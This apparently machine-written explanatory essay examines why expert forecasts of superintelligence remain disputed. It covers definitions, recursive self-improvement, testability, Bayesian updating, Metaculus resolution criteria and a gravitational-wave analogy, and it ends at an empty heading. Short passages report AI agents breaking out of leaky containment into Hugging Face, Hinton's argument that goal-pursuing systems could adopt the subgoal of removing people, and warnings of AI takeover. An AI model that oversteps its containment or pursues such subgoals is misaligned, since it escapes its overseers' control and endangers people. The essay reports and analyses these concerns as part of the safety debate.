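# Why forecasts of superintelligence remain disputed among experts

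## What is being disputed, and why might the dispute last?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Computer scientists, philosophers and company executives have argued since the 1960s about whether anyone will build it, how soon, and what the consequences would be. Proponents think it likely within a few decades or sooner, whether they welcome it or fear it. Different skeptics doubt different parts of that forecast.

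Experts with the same credentials disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of the Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind current AI. Hinton now warns that people may lose control of the machines his research helped make possible. LeCun said in an interview that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

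### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks, is a lower bar than superintelligence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a threshold for either. Without one, people can disagree about whether superintelligence has already arrived. In November 2026 Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem related to prime numbers. He had worked it out with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Elon Musk, who has large business interests in AI, declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice, and that no robot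 comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. A month earlier Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, had estimated that superintelligence was a year to 18 months away.

Part of this dispute is about what "superintelligence" means. One proof, however great, does not show that a system is better than humans at virtually every cognitive task. But LeCun's counterexamples rely on driving and physical skill, and it is unclear how much of either a standard for cognitive tasks should include. People who agree on every fact about current systems could still disagree about whether superintelligence exists.

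Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in capability driven by that loop. The classic account is the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good opens the essay by saying that the survival of mankind depends on building such a machine early.

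In the passages that organism.earth has collected from his essay, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make. Good added a condition, which was still discussed long afterwards, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

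Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because the step from better machines to an explosion needs an assumption about returns. Suppose the first machine achieves a gain in capability of *g*, and each later generation adds a gain *r* times as large as the one before. The total gain is then *g*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …). If *r* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. If *r* is one half, the sum never passes 2*g*, so capability levels off even though every machine designs a better one. Speed matters too, since a loop that needs ten years of experiments per generation would not look like an explosion to people living through it. Good's definition specifies neither *r* nor the time per generation, so people who accept his logic can still expect very different futures.

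### Five claims in one forecast

The forecast that proponents defend combines at least five claims: that superintelligence is possible, that it is near, that it will come fast, that it will transform society, and that it is dangerous. "Near" refers to the calendar date, while "fast" refers to the time between AI of roughly human ability and AI far beyond it, so someone may expect a sudden jump after a long wait, or a slow climb that starts early. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible has no reason to fear it, but otherwise a person can easily accept some of these claims and reject others, as many people in the public debate do.

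Few prominent disputants flatly deny that superintelligence is possible, though the computer scientist Cal Newport comes close. As the title of his *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* shows, even this kind of skeptic can consider AI development harmful. The position of Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, is less clear. In April 2025, he and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI resembles electricity or the internet rather than a separate and highly autonomous species. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by their critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, attributes to them the thesis "that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible" and rejects it. That is an opponent's paraphrase, and Narayanan's later statements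 are milder. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, he urged researchers to take recursive self-improvement seriously and ended with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence".

Experts disagree about how near superintelligence is. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a report on the first Hinton Lectures, says Hinton told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed. At the same event, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano's claim is stronger than Hinton's because it gives a timeframe for a catastrophe, not just a capability. The views of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, are closer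 to theirs than to Yann LeCun's. The French trade site Developpez.com, in *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026), contrasted Amodei's expectation of exponential progress and near-term catastrophic risk with LeCun's view that scaling up language models will not produce human-level intelligence.

LeCun doubts a particular method, which implies a longer wait only if nobody finds a better one soon, and he has founded a company, AMI Labs, to pursue an alternative. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has raised a related objection for years. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued for combining neural networks with explicit manipulation of symbols. A person can hold that view and still think that machines will one day surpass people at everything.

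Narayanan disagrees with the proponents mainly about the speed of progress and of its effects. He told the machine-learning conference that no milestone a company might reach in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He also said that the "normal technology" framework holds unless and until there is some future discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, a condition that people on both sides tend to leave out. In an interview with Persuasion, he argued that AI will transform society, but over decades rather than months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also expects a transformation. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) expected change of a magnitude that no living person has experienced. But he described the pace of development as "breakneck speed", which calls for very different preparations than a change over decades would.

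Clark also shows that a person can build the technology without wanting it soon. He wrote that slowing development to give humanity more time would likely be good if it could be coordinated, but that without global coordination, commercial and geopolitical rivalry will keep the race going.

The harshest language in the dispute is about danger, but Hinton and LeCun agree on more here than their headlines suggest. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an argument from Hinton that does not depend on malice. Today's systems mainly work to achieve whatever goal people give them, and a system pursuing a goal may derive subgoals, one of which could be to get rid of people. LeCun, asked about OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, said that they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the companies had built leaky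 enclosures for them. Both men describe software that pursues an assigned goal past the limits its owners intended. LeCun calls the resulting incidents "totally preventable". Hinton doubts that prevention can keep working as the gap in ability grows, and compares it to a five-year-old supervising an adult. They disagree about whether containment that competent engineers could build today would still hold against a system far more capable than the engineers.

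Incidents with present-day agents are only weak evidence about that crux. They show that containment failed in particular cases, but not whether better containment would have worked then or would work later.

### Direction, speed and scale

In the November essay *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams proposes a way to sort these disagreements. He groups the proponents' views into what he calls the superintelligence perspective, which holds that within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly yield systems far beyond the most capable humans, and that those systems will radically change the world very shortly after they arrive. In each of these three claims, Williams separates the direction of the change from how fast and how large it will be.

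Williams sympathizes with what he calls responsible skepticism, which he attributes to the psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI policy researcher Séb Krier and Narayanan, among others. A responsible skeptic admits that AI capabilities are advancing rapidly and does not assume that human thought depends on a mysterious mechanism no machine could copy. But the skeptic starts with strong doubt about predictions of the largest and fastest transformation in history, because such events hardly ever happen. Williams thinks such reasons have force but that none is decisive. In his view, even the best of them show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual than proponents expect, not that the overall direction will be different.

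Good's essay shows how a claim about direction can be separated from a forecast of the date. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument from machine design to an intelligence explosion contains no date, so the missed date didn't refute it. A skeptic may fairly object that a claim about direction risks little, because a missed deadline never refutes it. Williams could answer that the direction still matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to prepare.

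The distinction does not cover the whole dispute. Danger is not among Williams's three claims, and Hinton and LeCun disagree about it for reasons other than pace. Hinton expects control to fail as machines improve, while LeCun expects engineers to manage it. Narayanan and Kapoor also resist the idea that they and their opponents differ only by degree. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. They add that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. If they are right, compromising on dates would not reconcile the two sides, because each interprets the same events through a different account of how technology changes the world.

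### Why doubt might be durable

In 2018, Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, asked what would happen if someone deliberately tried to keep doubt about superintelligence alive. The institute's summary of his paper, *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), starts from the tobacco industry's effort to sow doubt about cancer and considers whether the same could happen with superintelligence. Baum calls public doubt politicized when it serves some purpose other than understanding the question better. He found only hints of this in 2018, but he gave four reasons why politicized doubt would be unusually effective if it came. Most of what he said also applies to sincere doubt.

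The people best placed to judge whether superintelligence is coming are the computer scientists who would build it, and they and their employers have a reason to avoid restrictions. With most other hazards, outside scientists assess the risk. Baum compared the situation to leaving the study of smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco, and he expected it to produce many persuasive skeptics.

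That expectation has proved only partly right. By 2026 some of the best-known warnings came from the builders, and LeCun was complaining that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were frightening the public by saying AI could kill everyone. Baum had also noted that a company might voice concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluting firms advertise their care for the environment. Whatever position the builders take, outsiders can neither ignore their testimony nor treat it as disinterested.

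Baum's next factor was the long history of skepticism about superintelligence in mainstream computer science, where grand promises had more than once ended in an "AI winter", a period of shrinking interest and funding. Because of this history, he expected many skeptics to have no company paying them. He thought they might be especially convincing for that reason, and that others could use their sincere doubts to mislead people.

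Baum also pointed to the companies' reach. In 2018 the corporations doing AGI research included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu, which together ran much of the world's social media and search. These firms owned their channels, whereas tobacco and oil companies had to buy space in other people's newspapers and broadcasts. Baum thought this position deserved watching, but he did not claim that the firms would exploit it. The same channels can spread alarm or enthusiasm as readily as doubt.

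The remaining factor is the difficulty of resolving uncertainty about superintelligence, which would sustain disagreement even if nobody had anything to gain. Baum argued that this difficulty is inherent because the technology is hypothetical and differs in kind from anything that exists. And if the mere existence of a superintelligent system could be catastrophic, nobody can responsibly build one to see what happens.

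Baum compared AI with climate change. People can already observe the moderate form of each, while the catastrophic form has not occurred and may never occur. But climate projections rest on fairly simple physics. Greenhouse gases let some wavelengths of radiation through more easily than others, and thermodynamics gives the heating that follows when the gases build up. Clouds, ice, oceans and ecosystems account for much of the remaining scientific uncertainty, but researchers can demonstrate both of the basic effects in a laboratory with modest equipment. Projections about AI have to rely on notions of intelligence, which as Baum put it "is not so simple at all". He concluded that scholars were less likely to agree about superintelligence than they had been about the climate.

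AI forecasters have more evidence now than they had in 2018. Williams cites measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, of the length of software tasks that leading systems complete half the time. That length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024. This is evidence against the claim that progress has stalled. It also weakens Baum's contrast between AI forecasting and the physics of the greenhouse effect, but the contrast still holds. Climate scientists can explain why more carbon dioxide produces more warming. The causes of METR's trend are much less well understood, and forecasters who extend it have no comparably simple theory to predict how long it will continue or whether success at software tasks will carry over to everything else.

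Baum declined to say which side was right. He accepted that skeptics might be correct that superintelligence will never be built, will not be dangerous, or does not yet merit certain kinds of attention. He also accepted that regulation might do harm and that politicized doubt might help by holding it off. He committed only to the view that the subject deserves some attention now, and noted that he would not have written the paper otherwise.

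### The same question for belief and for doubt

Other writers have been less restrained about their opponents' reasoning and motives. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) surveyed the skeptics and sorted their arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which leaves no category for a skeptic who is right. They also promise in the introduction to reveal the critics' motivations, but later say that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive. LeCun, who is on the skeptics' side, does much the same. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", and he attributed to "paranoia" the fears of people in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

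Explaining why a belief persists does not show that it is false. A frightened person may be frightened of something real, and a scientist whose salary depends on reassuring the public may be right to reassure it. Such an explanation can be a reason to give less weight to someone's bare word, but not to an argument or measurement that others can check. Anyone who asks whether money, training, reputation or social circle keeps the skeptics doubting should also ask whether the same things keep the believers convinced.

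Experts' forecasts are not always independent of one another. Hinton used to expect dangers of this kind in about a decade, but he began to consider a much earlier date after reading Christiano's forecasts, according to the Bulgarian daily 24 Chasa, in *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* (2026). The two men's warnings in November are therefore weaker evidence than two independent warnings would be. Similarly, agreement among a generation of computer scientists is weaker evidence if they all learned their caution from the same AI winters.

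## What makes superintelligence forecasts hard to test?

The usual way to test a forecaster is to compare many forecasts with what happened. If a weather service gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on 60 of them, its forecasts were clearly too low. Superintelligence will arrive at most once, so forecasts of its arrival can't be tested this way. If someone gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, neither outcome would show that the estimate was wrong, because a 10% chance means it probably won't arrive by then but could.

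One remedy is to check how the same person has done on other questions, but that helps only if the skill carries over, and it doesn't always. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, they did significantly worse. People may transfer their skill better than those systems did, but a good record on elections is still weak evidence that someone's forecast about a machine nobody has built is right.

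### Which past events resemble it?

To estimate the chance of an event with no history of its own, forecasters usually start from how often similar events, called a reference class, have occurred. This works well for insurers because 40-year-old drivers are much alike. There is no agreed reference class for superintelligence. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that includes electricity, agriculture and the rise of humans. The panel's experts spread their probability across all three levels. These precedents are very different, since electricity took decades to change the economy, while the rise of humans made one species dominant over the others.

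Even people who agree on a reference class can disagree about what to count as a trial. Under a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* trials without a success is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the usual birth date of AI research, counts as one trial, there have been 70 failures and the chance for the coming year is about 1.4%. If trials are instead measured by research effort, and the total doubles every two years, the coming year will add about 41% to all the work ever done, and the same rule gives roughly 29%. The rule is crude and the doubling time is made up for illustration, but the two answers differ by a factor of about 20 because of the choice of what to count, not because of any fact about AI.

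### How long would waiting take?

Many forecasts of superintelligence have no deadline, or give a probability for each year without end. Waiting does test such forecasts, but slowly.

Even forecasts of superintelligence that differ tenfold can take decades to tell apart. Suppose forecaster A gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, and forecaster B gives it 1%. A year without it then has a probability of 0.90 under A's forecast and 0.99 under B's. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival, is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 in B's favor. The ratios for successive years multiply, so after *n* years without superintelligence the evidence favors B by 1.1 to the power *n*. Reaching 20 to 1, a demanding but not extreme standard of evidence, takes ln 20 / ln 1.1, or about 31, years.

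A bolder forecast is much easier to test. If forecaster A gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving each year and forecaster B gives it 1%, each year without it favors B by 0.99/0.50, or 1.98 to 1. After five such years, the ratio is about 30 to 1.

Suppose forecaster A gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving each year, and forecaster B gives it 1%. At least early on, an arrival would be more informative than a year without one. An arrival in the first year would favor A over B by 10 to 1. That advantage shrinks with each year of waiting, and from year 26 on, an arrival would favor B, slightly at first, even though A had given it a higher chance each year.

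Real forecasters seldom assume that the chance of superintelligence arriving is the same every year. Someone who puts nearly all the probability in the 2040s loses no credibility if it hasn't arrived by 2030, whichever side of the dispute they are on. Other forecasts will be tested soon, such as Paul Christiano's warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's forecast will be tested almost as soon. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He wrote that it would be "surprising to me but not shocking" if nobody does anything to slow development and nothing close to such a system exists by the end of 2028.

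Mowshowitz notes that his timelines become longer if companies or governments limit the pace of AI development. That condition is reasonable, since a warning that people heed should not count against the person who gave it. But it makes the forecast harder to test after a slowdown. If the predicted date passes without superintelligence, a proponent can blame the limits, and a skeptic can say that progress would have stalled anyway. Observers can't determine who is right because they can't see what would have happened without the slowdown.

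### Questions that science can ask but not answer

Waiting does not help us test the claim that superintelligence would be dangerous. The direct test is to build one, and Seth Baum pointed out that doing so could cause the very catastrophe the claim predicts.

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg gave such questions a name. He called a question of fact trans-scientific if it can be stated in the language of science but science cannot answer it. His first example was the genetic effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure regulators then accepted, should raise the rate by half a percent. Checking that directly would require about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, and still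 195 million at 60%.

Weinberg added that no finite experiment, however large, can prove that something is totally harmless. Similarly, no number of years without superintelligence would prove that it is impossible, although a single working system would refute that claim.

Another of Weinberg's cases, the catastrophic reactor accident, is more relevant to the dispute about danger. Engineers estimated the odds by tracing how component failures could combine and multiplying the known failure rates, and got perhaps one in 10 million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such figures, partly because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail. Checking them directly would mean running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. He also noted that engineers work out the faults of a jet engine on a full-scale prototype, but that for a huge dam or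 a large breeder reactor a prototype is "out of the question". They have to extrapolate from smaller ones, and so does anyone who judges the safety of a superintelligent system by watching weaker systems.

A letter in *Minerva*, the journal that had published Weinberg's essay, replied under the same title that his trans-scientific category mixed questions science is inherently unable to answer with questions it can't answer with current knowledge. Forecasts of superintelligence raise both kinds. People will know in 2035 whether a system that meets an agreed definition exists by then, but they may not be able to learn whether a given method of control would hold against a mind far beyond its designers' until someone takes the risk of trying it. How much of that risk to accept is partly a question of values. Weinberg also called such questions trans-scientific, though in a different sense,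 because more evidence would not settle them.

The comparison with the mice is poor in one respect. The mice had a definite mutation rate, and a large enough laboratory could have counted the mutations. With superintelligence, people haven't agreed on what to count, so a larger laboratory wouldn't help.

Weinberg thought the boundary of what science can settle could move. Engineers had learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of what the original standards allowed, and levels so near zero left much less to argue about. Better ways of controlling AI might likewise shrink the part of the safety question that nobody can test. He was less hopeful about the scientists, writing that neither side in the bitter argument over low-level radiation was quite willing to say that the question was unresolvable. He thought the experts' first duty was to make clear where the science stops.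 In the dispute over superintelligence, that duty would apply equally to those who issue warnings and those who dismiss them.

### Why shared evidence can widen the gap

New AI systems appear every few months and provide evidence about superintelligence before the final outcome is known. As people learn from this evidence, their forecasts may move further apart, even if everyone reasons correctly.

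Suppose one person gives superintelligence within 20 years a probability of 60% and another gives it 2%. Then a new result comes out, and both agree that the result is three times as likely if superintelligence will arrive in that time as if it won't. Under Bayes' rule, each person converts their probability to odds and multiplies by three. The proponent's odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of about 82%. The skeptic's odds rise from about 0.020 to 0.061, or about 6%. The gap between them grows from 58 to 76 percentage points, although both accepted the same evidence and updated correctly.

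The gap grows because percentages near zero move very little in absolute terms. The skeptic's probability has almost tripled, a larger proportional change than the proponent's. Anyone who measures open-mindedness in percentage points would wrongly judge the skeptic to be less open-minded.

Now let the skeptic judge the ratio to be 1, meaning that the result was just as likely either way. The skeptic stays at 2%, and the gap becomes 80 points. From outside, it is hard to tell a skeptic who took the evidence seriously (6%) from one who thought it worthless (2%). The difference shows only as results pile up. This table continues the example with further independent results, each of which the proponent judges to have a ratio of 3:

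| Results so far | Proponent | Skeptic who judges the ratio to be 3 | Gap | Gap if the skeptic judges it to be 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2% | 58 points | 58 points |
| 1 | 82% | 6% | 76 points | 80 points |
| 2 | 93% | 16% | 78 points | 91 points |
| 3 | 98% | 36% | 62 points | 96 points |
| 5 | 99.7% | 83% | 17 points | 98 points |

A skeptic and a proponent who start with different estimates will eventually converge if they agree on how much the evidence is worth, but if they disagree about that, more evidence can leave them as far apart as possible. A skeptic who puts the chance of superintelligence at 2% after five results that the proponent considers strong is not necessarily being stubborn, because the skeptic may have expected all five from systems that will never amount to superintelligence. Likewise, a proponent who treats every missed date as uninformative has no reason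 to lower their estimate when another one passes.

The results also need to be independent. Five results from the same kind of test may provide little more evidence than one, and someone who multiplies by 3 for each result will end up overconfident.

### Agreeing on a rule in advance

People can also disagree about whether the forecast event has happened. Past tests of machine intelligence have tended to lose their authority once machines passed them or came close. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that a computer could beat the world chess champion while lacking the general intelligence to play checkers, and that for decades people thought it nearly impossible for a machine to pass the Turing test by passing for a human in typed conversation. Proponents often complain that the standard changes whenever machines meet it. Skeptics can answer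 that the chess program showed that playing chess well takes less general intelligence than people had assumed. There is no good way to choose between these accounts without a rule written down beforehand.

The investor Nathan Benaich is unusually accountable for his forecasts, but a recent one has no rule for grading it. His annual *State of AI Report* ends with predictions for the next 12 months, and he grades the previous year's. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article whose title asks whether the AGI forecast will be graded, reports that he gave himself two hits, five partial hits and three misses on his ten predictions from 2025. He also committed to grading a prediction with several conditions on all of them, not just the easiest. The last of his nine new predictions, published in October 2026, reads "AGI 2027". Lee points out that it doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say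 what would make it a hit.

Forecasters try to prevent this with a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for judging the forecast right or wrong. The most detailed ones are on Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit forecasts. In an early version of a question that opened in January 2020, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system had to meet four conditions, all easy for a typical college graduate:

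- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous word that readers can interpret only by using common sense
- reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
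- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Metaculus now calls this target "weakly general AI", so the label shifted while the question was still open.

A second question, about the "first general AI system", has stricter requirements. The prediction market Manifold reproduces them in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio, with judges instructed to unmask the machine by asking difficult questions. It must average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer. When equipped with suitable robotic hardware, it must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions.

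These rules are precise, but they can fail to measure what people want to know. A system that ran a research laboratory but could not handle the model car would fail the second test. A judge might expose a chatbot by asking for something its maker had trained it to refuse, which has little to do with intelligence. Neither question is about superintelligence, since a system could meet every condition without surpassing the best humans at most things.

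Settling the questions also depends on judgment. A "confident credible statement" from a system's developers can be enough to settle either one, although the developers have an obvious interest in the answer. Disputed cases can go to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses.

Under the Forecasting Research Institute's rule, AGI exists when more than half of its expert panel agrees that it does. The panelists apply a definition that requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote to the same article instead defines the threshold as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a harder standard to meet.

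This definition is much closer than a video game to what the public argument is about, and a panel can respond to events that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. But expert agreement becomes the test, in a field where experts are known for disagreeing. A panelist might be certain that AGI will exist in 2035 but expect most colleagues to deny it until 2040. Her correct answer to the institute's question would then be 2040, which combines a belief about machines with a belief about her colleagues. Readers who see only the date can't separate the two. The panel could also declare AGI too early because of a wave of enthusiasm, or keep refusing to declare it after the definition has been met.

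### What a moving median can show

The Metaculus questions have an advantage that a single survey lacks. The site keeps them open and publishes the median of its users' forecasts, the date that the event is as likely to beat as to miss. For weakly general AI it has moved like this:

| Reading | Median date | Distance ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| Metaculus, 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
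| Metaculus, 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months |
| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months |

Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median date moved eight months later. Eight months had also passed, so the predicted wait was unchanged and the later date was not a sign of growing doubt. Similarly, Forecaster A, who always gives a 10% chance per year, will always have a median about six and a half years ahead, so that median date will move a day later every day without any change of mind. Between June and October 2026, however, the median date moved more than nine months closer in four months, so either the forecasters changed their views or the mix of forecasters changed.

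The same happened to the harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). In August 2025, its median forecast was July 2032. The median had risen to June 2033 by October and fallen to November 2030 a year later, according to the latest Metaculus figures.

Revising a forecast does not test it. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, down from October 2042 about a year earlier and from 2050 in early 2020. January 2026 has passed, and the question is still open. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because a median is a date that forecasters give an even chance of missing. The miss favors even a rival who had thought the event impossible by then by only 2 to 1. The earlier drop is a bigger problem for the forecasters. If they could have foreseen in 2020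 that they would soon name a date two decades earlier, they should have named it then. Either the news surprised them badly or their first estimates were poor, and the median alone doesn't show which.

On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus users' lower quartile, the date by which they gave the event a 25% chance, was 23 September 2026, already a month in the past. Some users may not have updated old forecasts. But the rules date the event to the first public description of a system that someone later judges to qualify, so others may believe that such a system already exists and has not yet been judged.

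Metaculus also asks how long it will take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence. In October 2026, the median of 357 forecasters was 28.1 months, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from about eight months to nearly ten years. Adding the median to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives a date of around January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median date for the "first general AI system". Medians from different groups can't strictly be added, but superintelligence might well come first under these criteria, because the general AI question requires a robot that can build the model Ferrari. Without the criteria, the dates would suggest that forecasters expect superintelligence before general AI.

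## Why can a test leave experts divided?

People who agree in advance on what would count as success can still disagree about whether a particular test was good enough to detect it. Between 1969 and about 1975, for example, physicists argued over whether Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland had detected gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts when massive bodies accelerate. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed them during the argument and used the case in his book *Changing Order* (1985) to show how experts can reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

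### What Weber built and reported

A metal bar rings at its own natural frequency when something strikes it. Weber reasoned that a gravitational wave of the same frequency would leave a bar ringing very faintly. *Passion for Gravitational Waves* (2018) describes his detector as an aluminum cylinder weighing 1.2 metric tons, about 1.5 meters long and 61 centimeters across, with a natural frequency of 1,657 hertz. It hung in a vacuum chamber on filters that blocked outside vibration. Quartz crystals on its surface turned any strain in the metal into a voltage.

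With a single bar, Weber couldn't tell a gravitational wave from a passing truck or the heat motion of the bar's own atoms, so he ran two bars far apart and looked for moments when both jumped at the same time. In 1969 he listed 17 such coincidences between bars in Maryland and at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, about 1,000 kilometers away, according to *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016).

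Some coincidences happen by chance. To estimate how many, Weber shifted one recording in time relative to the other. A wave moving at the speed of light reaches both bars almost simultaneously, so coincidences that appear after the shift must be due to chance. Only an excess of coincidences at zero delay counts as evidence of a wave.

The number of accidental coincidences depends heavily on the threshold, the height a jump must reach to count. Suppose each bar crosses the threshold at random 100 times a day, and a coincidence is when both bars cross it within half a second of each other. Chance will then produce 100 × 100 / 86,400 coincidences a day, or about one every nine days. If a lower threshold lets each bar cross 1,000 times a day, there will be almost 12 a day. Someone who tries many thresholds on the same data can therefore choose the one that makes chance look most like a signal.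 Weber's critics accused him of doing this, and he denied it.

The signals also seemed far too frequent. In Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin writes that Weber's rate was about 1,000 times the rate physicists expected from calculations using Einstein's theory. *The Search for Gravitational Waves* explains that if one event a day came from the center of the galaxy, as Weber claimed, the galaxy would be losing so much mass that its outermost stars would visibly change position. Weber's defenders could still suppose that the source was much closer, or that something was focusing the waves on the Earth.

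### Why failed replications did not refute him

About ten groups tried to repeat Weber's result and none confirmed it, according to *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010). Richard Garwin built a similar detector at IBM that registered one pulse in six months. *Gravitation radiation observations* (2017) attributes that pulse to noise.

Each failure could mean that there were no waves of the strength Weber claimed, or that the new detector didn't work. The detectors differed in their materials, sensors and electronics, and in the statistics their builders used to separate signals from noise. Any of these differences might explain why a detector found nothing. Feiten notes in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of seminar slides on Collins's chapter, that Weber criticized all six negative experiments Collins considered. Weber's own critics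 found fault with five of them.

Physicists need a good detector to learn whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth. To check that a detector is good, they need to see whether it gives the right result, but the right result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

Researchers can escape the circle if they can recognize success in some other way. Collins had also followed a scientist named Harrison, who struggled to build a type of gas laser even though he had experience with such lasers and knew the experts. Once Harrison had corrected his errors, nobody needed a theory to see that the laser worked, because it could "vaporize concrete, or whatever", as Collins put it in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*. Gravitational-wave detectors had no comparable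 effect to show that they worked.

A numerical example shows how the regress works. Suppose two physicists give a new detector an even chance of being good enough to register Weber's waves if they exist. One is 90% sure that the waves exist, and the other is only 10% sure. The detector then registers nothing. By Bayes' rule, the believer's confidence in the waves falls only to 82%, but their confidence in the detector falls from 50% to 9%. The doubter's confidence in the waves falls to 5%, and their confidence in the detector only to 47%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, but the believer has mainly concluded that the detector is probably bad.

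If a separate check had already convinced the believer that the detector was 99% likely to be good, the same null result would have cut the believer's confidence in the waves from 90% to 8%. The dispute therefore depended on whether such a check was available.

Collins found that physicists judged one another's work partly on grounds that had little to do with the apparatus. Between 1972 and 1975 they mentioned the experimenters' honesty, intelligence, past failures and nationality, and the prestige of their universities. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could establish whether the findings were valid. Feiten objects that this doesn't follow, because people may use personal criteria even when scientific ones are available. A busy physicist might rely on a colleague's reputation because checking the electronics would take months.

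### Franklin's objection and Collins's reply

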